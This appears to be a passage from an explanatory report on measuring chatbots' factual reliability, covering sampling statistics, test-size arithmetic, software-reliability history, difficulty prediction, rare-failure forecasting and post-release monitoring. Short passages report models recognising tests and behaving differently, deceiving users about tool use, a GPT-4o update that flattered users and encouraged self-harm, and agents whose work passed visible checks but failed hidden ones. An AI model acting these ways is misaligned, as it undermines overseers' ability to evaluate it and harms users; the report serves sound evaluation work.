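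Many of the chatbots' answers to Full Fact's questions were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But when asked what year England last won a major football tournament, several chatbots correctly answered 2025 on some days and answered 2022 on others. The women's team won the European Championship in both years.

Random sampling alone could produce this pattern. If a chatbot has a 90% chance of answering correctly each time, it will be wrong on about seven of 70 days, even if the product and the web stay the same. Different search results or an update could also explain the change. Asking the question 20 times on one day would help separate these causes. If the answers varied within minutes, the cause would more likely be sampling or unstable search results than an update.

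Other errors had a clearer origin. On 4 August, Gemini put the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026 at 12,210. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total of 14,526 up to 1 August, but had not subtracted the arrivals on 1 August. The arithmetic was correct and the sources were current, so no measurement of what Gemini's weights contain would have predicted the mistake.

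On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly payment for asylum seekers as £8.86, which the government had raised to £9.95 in June 2025. Several chatbots presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. An old fact in the weights or an old web page could explain any of these answers.

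Search can also improve an answer over time. In separate work published in August, Full Fact found that some chatbots corrected a mistake within days, often citing a newly published fact check. Someone who tested such a chatbot before and after the fact check appeared would have rated its reliability differently, even though the model itself might not have changed.

### Small average changes and large changes on one topic

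The evidence for a small average change is strong. Wang and colleagues found an average gap of 3.4 points between APIs and chatbots, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6, and the gap ran in the same direction for all seven systems. They also found much larger gaps on particular tests. The largest were on tests that involved judging personal disputes and interpreting ambiguous sentences. The largest gap on factual recall was 9.8 points, measured across all subjects combined.

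The study could not have detected a large change in one factual topic. Its AA-Omniscience sample had fewer than five questions for each of the benchmark's 42 topics. If a chatbot's accuracy fell by 40 points in tax law and stayed the same in 41 other topics of equal size, its average would fall by less than one point, which is smaller than any gap in the table.

The voting test has the opposite limitation. It found a very high error rate for one product on one topic, but nobody asked the bare model the same questions without its search tool and instructions. Claude's weights may have contained old deadlines, in which case the deployed product would be about as unreliable as the bare model. Or its search tool may have returned an outdated page, in which case the product could be worse. Large changes on a single factual topic are therefore plausible, and the sycophancy result shows that deployment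 can come with changes of that size, but none of these studies has measured one on a factual topic.

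## How much testing assurance on every topic would take

If a model answers 299 questions on a topic without a mistake, a tester can be 95% confident that it is right at least 99% of the time on that topic. Meeting the same standard on all 42 AA-Omniscience topics would take 12,558 correct answers in a row, and stricter standards on more topics would take millions. These figures hold only under conditions that tests seldom meet, such as test questions that match what users ask and a system that doesn't change.

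### From a perfect score to an error rate

Suppose a model answers every question that users might ask on a topic and gets a share p of them wrong. If a tester picks n of those questions at random, the chance that the model gets them all right is (1 − p)^n. A model with a 5% error rate has a 36% chance of a perfect score on 20 questions, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the model is reliable on that topic.

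The tester wants to know the highest error rate that could plausibly lie behind a perfect score. By convention, statisticians often treat a chance below 5% as implausible, which gives:

- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The result is a 95% upper bound on the error rate, which means that if the true rate is above some limit, a test of this length will wrongly put it below that limit less than one time in twenty.

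If each test has a one-in-twenty chance of passing a topic whose error rate is just above the limit, about 50 out of 1,000 such topics would pass by luck. To keep the chance of even one false pass below 5%, the tester can limit each test's chance of a false pass to 5% divided by the number of topics, which makes each test longer.

| Standard | Questions per topic | Topics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
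| 99% right, each topic judged separately | 299 | 42 | 12,558 |
| 99% right, all bounds holding together | 670 | 42 | 28,140 |
| 99.9% right, each topic judged separately | 2,995 | 1,000 | about 3.0 million |
| 99.9% right, all bounds holding together | 9,899 | 1,000 | about 9.9 million |

The first edition of AA-Omniscience had about 143 questions per topic, and version 1.1 has about 71. A perfect score would show only, with 95% confidence, that the error rate was below 2.1% with 143 questions or 4.1% with 71. Models get many of these questions wrong, so their scores give an estimate of the error rate rather than just an upper limit. If a model gets 60% of 71 questions right, the 95% confidence interval extends about 11 percentage points either side.

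A good model can easily fail a test that allows no mistakes. A model that is right 99.9% of the time on every topic would make 12 or 13 mistakes, on average, in the 12,558 questions, and would almost certainly fail on at least one topic. A tester can allow for a mistake or two by asking more questions. Showing 99% reliability on a topic takes 473 questions if the model makes one mistake and 628 if it makes two.

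The more often people use a model, the stricter the standard should be. A model with a 1% error rate has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 questions. At that rate, a hospital whose staff ask 1,000 questions a day would get about ten wrong answers a day, and with a 0.1% error rate it would still get about one.

### What the formula assumes

The tester has to draw questions in the same proportions as users will ask them. Software engineers call this mix the operational profile, and *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of questions about adult doses and 20% of questions about children's doses. In a hospital where nine questions in ten are about adults, its error rate is 2.9%. In a children's hospital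 with the opposite mix, it is 18.1%. AA-Omniscience drops easy questions, so its scores do not estimate the error rate in either hospital.

The questions must also be independent. If a tester writes ten questions from each of 30 documents, and the model tends to know a document thoroughly or not at all, the 300 questions may provide little more information than 30 would. In the extreme case, a perfect score would only show that the error rate was below 9.5%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive cautious bounds that include the assessor's doubts about independence, so a tester need not assume it.

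Marking errors matter more as the standard rises. If markers overlook half of a model's mistakes, the tester needs twice as many questions for the same bound. If half a per cent of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model will appear to make about 15 mistakes in 2,995 questions and fail. Marking 3 million answers at one minute each would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work.

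The system also has to stay fixed, but hosts and developers often change the search tool, system prompt or weights without announcing it.

Finally, the tester has to define the topics before looking at the results. If a model makes 20 mistakes in 2,000 law questions, someone who defines the topics afterwards can easily pick out 299 questions that it answered correctly and call them a topic. A test of law as a whole may also miss a narrow subject. If Swiss inheritance law makes up one law question in a thousand, a random sample of 299 will probably include no questions about it.

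### What engineers learned from critical software

Engineers had to make the same calculation when computers began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Testing a single copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

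Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the testing enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Common faults appear first, and each later one is rarer. The long tail of facts could cause a similar problem for a language model, because retraining it on the mistakes testers find would correct common errors first and leave obscure ones.

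Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period without failures implies about the future. For an observer with no other information, the chance that a system will run for another t hours without failing, after t₀ hours without a failure, is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a one-half chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. Similarly, a model that has answered 300 questions without a mistake has only about an even chance of answering the next 300 correctly.

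A stronger conclusion needs other evidence, such as the developer's record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini put the next product's chance of meeting a standard at (n + 1) / (n + 2) if all n earlier ones met it and each product has the same unknown chance of doing so, which gives 83% after four successes. This estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that resemblance.

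Running enough tests would not take a million years for a language model, as it would for aircraft software, because software can send a model thousands of questions an hour. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can establish very high reliability for a system that receives few inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. But they warn that judging whether each output is correct often takes longer than producing it. For factual questions, this checking now takes most of the effort.

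### Objections to counting failures

People disagree about whether counting failures is the right approach. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, call the two extreme positions "statistical" and "perfectionist". Those who take the statistical position want reliability claims to rest on realistic testing or use, while perfectionists concentrate on evidence that the software has no faults. Nobody can apply the perfectionist approach to a language model's factual knowledge, since every current model gets some facts wrong.

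Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that software, unlike a coin, doesn't have a constant chance of success. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. Language models have similar faults. A model could answer every question about British tax rates correctly until 5 April and get many of them wrong on 6 April, when the new tax year starts. Testing it on a random sample of past questions would not reveal this fault.

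They also point out that any change to the software restarts the count unless someone can show that the change doesn't affect the earlier results. Running a program for 10,000 hours without a failure is much better evidence of reliability than finding and fixing ten faults in the same time. Likewise, a developer who corrects ten wrong answers cannot count the corrected set as a perfect score.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at the debate after 20 years. They wrote that the limit on what testing can establish depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. They said they had set no fixed limit, although many people had cited their work as setting one, often a failure rate of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, so doubts about whether the test equipment and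 the marking were correct had become more important.

These objections weaken the claim that a perfect score proves future reliability, but they don't provide a way to prove it with fewer questions. A model whose error rate jumps every April needs more testing than the formula implies, because the tester has to repeat the work after each change.

Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, that gives similar figures for reusing existing software. For 95% confidence, the table lists 300 uses without a failure at the lowest of four safety levels and 300,000 at the highest. The first figure nearly matches the 299 questions above because it comes from the same arithmetic. The table is guidance, not a requirement, and the standard attaches conditions to its use. Although the table was not written for language models, it gives a sense of how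 much evidence engineers expect for a single function.

### Pooling results from related topics

Testers could ask fewer questions by using results from one topic to estimate reliability on another. Suppose a model answers 18 of 20 questions on Swiss inheritance law correctly and averages 70% on other legal topics. Twenty questions are too few for a precise estimate, so an analyst might count that average as 40 extra questions, 28 of them answered correctly. The estimate for Swiss inheritance law becomes (18 + 28) / (20 + 40), or 77%.

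Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues developed HIP-LLM, a method that shares information between related subjects, such as coding in Python and coding in C++, but treats broad fields such as law and coding as separate. It then weights the results by how often users ask about each subject. They report that HIP-LLM gave a more nuanced picture of reliability on several benchmarks than existing methods did.

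HIP-LLM also starts from a range of prior beliefs instead of a single one. In the Swiss example, an analyst who thought accuracy on related topics could be anywhere from 70% to 90% would get estimates ranging from 77% to 90%. The wider the range of estimates, the more the answer depends on the analyst's prior beliefs.

Pooling helps only if the topics are alike. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026), a paper on combining economic studies, finds that pooling can reduce the error in a noisy estimate when the assumed relation is right but can add bias when it is wrong. The paper recommends reporting results for several strengths of pooling. The Swiss estimate is 83% if the other legal topics count as ten questions and 72% if they count as 200. A conclusion that appears only with strong pooling comes mostly from the assumption that the topics are alike.

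Pooling results across topics has a serious weakness when a topic has few questions of its own. We test such a topic separately because the model may be unusually bad at it, and pooling would pull that bad result towards the average. The problem Littlewood and Strigini describe, of measuring how similar products are, applies equally to topics.

### Predicting success from a question's demands

A second way to test with fewer questions is to learn what makes a question hard for a model and use that to predict its success on new ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called ADeLe, built for this purpose. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

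In one study, researchers collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and had GPT-4o rate each one on 18 scales, mostly from 0 to 5. The scales cover demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and how unusual the question is. A nineteenth measure records how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions and, for each model, trained a predictor that uses the ratings to estimate the model's chance of success on a question.

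The table gives averages over the 15 models. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The calibration error is the typical difference between the predicted probability of success and the actual success rate.

| Questions to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 1 point |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

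On new benchmarks, ADeLe's predictors did better than a fine-tuned language model that read the question text and had an AUROC of 0.69. They were least reliable for strong reasoning models facing unfamiliar questions, where users would need them most. The study covered 15 models, all of which are now old. For the best of them, OpenAI's o1, the predictors' AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

The calibration error matters most for assurance because it determines how well a tester could estimate a model's accuracy on a topic without marking any answers. An error of four points is small when accuracy is 70%, but too large for the tester to distinguish 99% accuracy from 95%.

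ADeLe also has only five knowledge scales, and one of them, "applied sciences", covers medicine, law, business and agriculture. A question about drug doses and one about inheritance law would therefore get the same prediction if their ratings matched, even if the model had learned one subject well and the other badly. Finer scales might fix this, but someone would have to test the models on each new subject to train the predictors.

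Later work shows how much the results depend on the questions. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) predicted difficulty from the text of a question. On one set of reasoning tasks, its method accounted for about 65% of the variation in difficulty. On WinoGrande, the test of ambiguous words, nearly all the competing methods accounted for almost none. People also struggled to judge difficulty on WinoGrande, agreeing with the measured difficulty on only 73% of pairs of questions. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) adds that difficulty for people differs from difficulty for a particular model, so a pharmacist's sense of which questions are hard may not help much.

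### Forecasting rare failures

Some failures are so rare that an ordinary test will probably miss them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast them from small samples. Their method uses the variation in a model's answers, since a prompt that usually gets a safe answer may produce a harmful one once in 1,000 attempts.

1. Estimate the probability p of the unwanted output for each test prompt.
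2. Convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Statistical theory suggests that these points lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to estimate the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

Jones and colleagues mostly tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

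A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can help a developer judge whether a dangerous output is likely to appear at all. It is too imprecise to certify factual reliability, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. The method also forecasts the result for the worst prompt rather than the average error rate. It assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as users' prompts, so it cannot reveal problems with topics the test set leaves out.

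Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed to test an individual prompt. A tester samples from an altered version of the model that produces the unwanted output more often, then gives each such output less weight to correct for this. If the altered version makes a particular error 100 times as often, each occurrence counts as one hundredth of an error. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) got reliable estimates for most harmful prompts with 1,000 samples instead of 10,000.

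This reduces the number of answers per question but not the number of questions. A tester who knows exactly how often a model gets one drug dose wrong still does not know how often it gets other doses wrong. The tester also cannot just search for mistakes and count them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure does not show how probable it is.

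### Replaying real conversations

Developers' records of what users have already asked are a better source of realistic questions than any benchmark. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses them. Researchers take conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counts unwanted behaviour in the replies.

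The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. Its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000, a 21-fold error. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, particularly in how tools worked. Better engineering might reduce these differences.

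Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed, beating that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

The same approach would provide factual questions in realistic proportions, at least for existing users, but it wouldn't solve the marking problem. A grading model can often detect forbidden content from the conversation alone, but it needs a trustworthy source to check a drug dose. The study excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, so it left out many professionals who ask specialist questions.

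Models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, and replaying real conversations helps with this too. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test far less often with real prompts than with OpenAI's traditional evaluations, and about as often as in ordinary use. They studied misbehaviour rather than factual recall, so their results can't establish whether a model abstains more or checks its work more carefully when a question looks like part of a quiz, though this is plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, treats models' ability to tell tests from real use as a growing obstacle to testing before release.

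### When the test cases become familiar

A test also becomes less informative when people use it to improve the system. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, November 2026) gave AI agents 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft. The agents had some example cases to work with, and the researchers scored the finished work on hidden cases. On 21 of the tasks, they also scored it on the examples, which let them measure how far scores fell from familiar cases to new ones.

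The three strongest models averaged 64 on the visible cases and 48 on the hidden ones. Across all 14 models, the average gap was about 18 points, but the agents had predicted only 5.5. One in seven software attempts passed every check on the visible cases and scored zero on the hidden ones.

The gap was larger where the hidden cases differed from the visible ones by design, averaging 23.8 points, compared with 10.6 where the researchers had drawn both sets in the same way. In one task, agents had to detect faults in machines that their data did not cover. Every attempt scored perfectly on the visible data, but scores on the new machines were far lower.

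Agents that got an extra hour and an instruction to test each change scored no better than agents that got only the extra hour. Cole and colleagues think the extra checks didn't help because the agents kept testing against the same limited cases.

The 18-point gap was measured on difficult engineering tasks rather than factual questions, so it doesn't show how far accuracy would fall on a new topic. The relevant comparison is with a hospital that adjusts its system prompt and search tool until a chatbot gets all 299 test questions right. The perfect score then shows how well the hospital adapted the system to those questions. The formula no longer applies, so the hospital needs to test the chatbot on 299 new questions.

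Visible scores predicted the models' ranking much better than their accuracy. They put the 14 models in almost the same order as the hidden scores did, with a correlation of 0.96. The main exception was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which would have risen from eighth place to fifth on the hidden scores. A buyer can therefore trust a benchmark's ranking more than the accuracy it reports, provided no developer has fitted its model to the test.

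### What a release decision can rest on

Bengio and colleagues argue that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a system will perform in practice. A developer who releases a model without assurance on every topic can still make a narrower claim, reduce the harm from errors and watch for problems afterwards.

The narrowest claims are the easiest to support. Showing that a chatbot is accurate on medicine would require a huge test, but a hospital could test whether one version, with search switched on, correctly answers its pharmacists' questions about doses. It could draw 299 questions at random from its records. If a pharmacist took ten minutes to check each answer, checking them all would take about 50 hours. The result would hold for that hospital, that version and that kind of question.

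Retrieval and abstention can reduce wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models that know relatively little but seldom guess may suit systems with search tools, because they can pass on the questions they can't answer. Knowledge in the weights still matters, since a model that doesn't recognise an acronym may search for the wrong thing. A tester has to include the search tool in the test and report how often the system abstains. If the system answers only 60% of questions, getting 299 answers takes about 500 questions.

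Companies can test a system in a simulation before giving a small group access. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a company that did this with customer-service agents. It could run a batch of 100 simulated cases in under ten minutes, and the simulation caught failed tool calls and a faulty server set-up before any customer saw them. But the simulation used made-up responses for tools that could change real records, so it did not test how those tools behaved. The company therefore relied on live results to decide what to release more widely.

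In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini raised the possibility that regulators could set a less strict requirement for critical software at first, while experience with the system accumulates. They wanted people to treat this openly as a decision about acceptable risk, and not to claim that the technical evidence proved more than it did.

Monitoring after release uses the most realistic questions, but somebody still has to mark the answers. Suppose a company checks 100 random answers a week. If the overall error rate rises to 5%, the company has a 99% chance of seeing at least one mistake in the first week. But if users spread their questions evenly over 42 topics, it will check only two or three answers on each. A serious problem in one topic could go unnoticed for weeks, so the company would do better to sample more heavily from topics where mistakes do more harm.

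Outside assessors can find problems that a developer missed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. After its release, outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Assessors without a developer's private records can also replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues did this with WildChat, a public collection of chats, and their forecasts were weaker but still informative.

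### Why downloadable weights are harder to monitor and withdraw

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o because it ran the model on its own servers. It couldn't do that with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. A developer can stop offering a file or publish a corrected version, but can't reliably stop people from using and sharing copies they already have.

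Suppose a developer discovers that its model gives a dangerous dose for a common medicine. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can add a filter for every user within hours. With an open-weight model, each host and hospital has to learn of the problem and install a fix. Some may never hear of it, because the developer often doesn't know who has a copy.

Monitoring is weaker for the same reason. The developer of an open-weight model generally doesn't see the questions people ask copies on other computers, so it can't sample the answers or notice that the model is answering badly on one topic. Users can also remove filters and retrain the model, so the developer's test results are a poor guide to the altered version. Casper and colleagues list staged release as one possible response. A developer can offer partial access first, watch for unexpected uses and change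 its plans before it publishes the weights.

Staged access matters more for an open-weight model because the developer can't recall the weights once they are published. But staged access doesn't remove the sampling problem, since a trial with a few thousand users may produce hundreds of questions about common medicines and none about Swiss inheritance law.

Downloadable weights also help a user who wants assurance on one topic. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep the same weights, settings and instructions for as long as it likes, so no unannounced update will force it to start its 299 test questions again. It can also record what its staff ask and check a sample of the answers. Its test results will still go out of date when medical guidance changes, and it will have to install any corrections itself.
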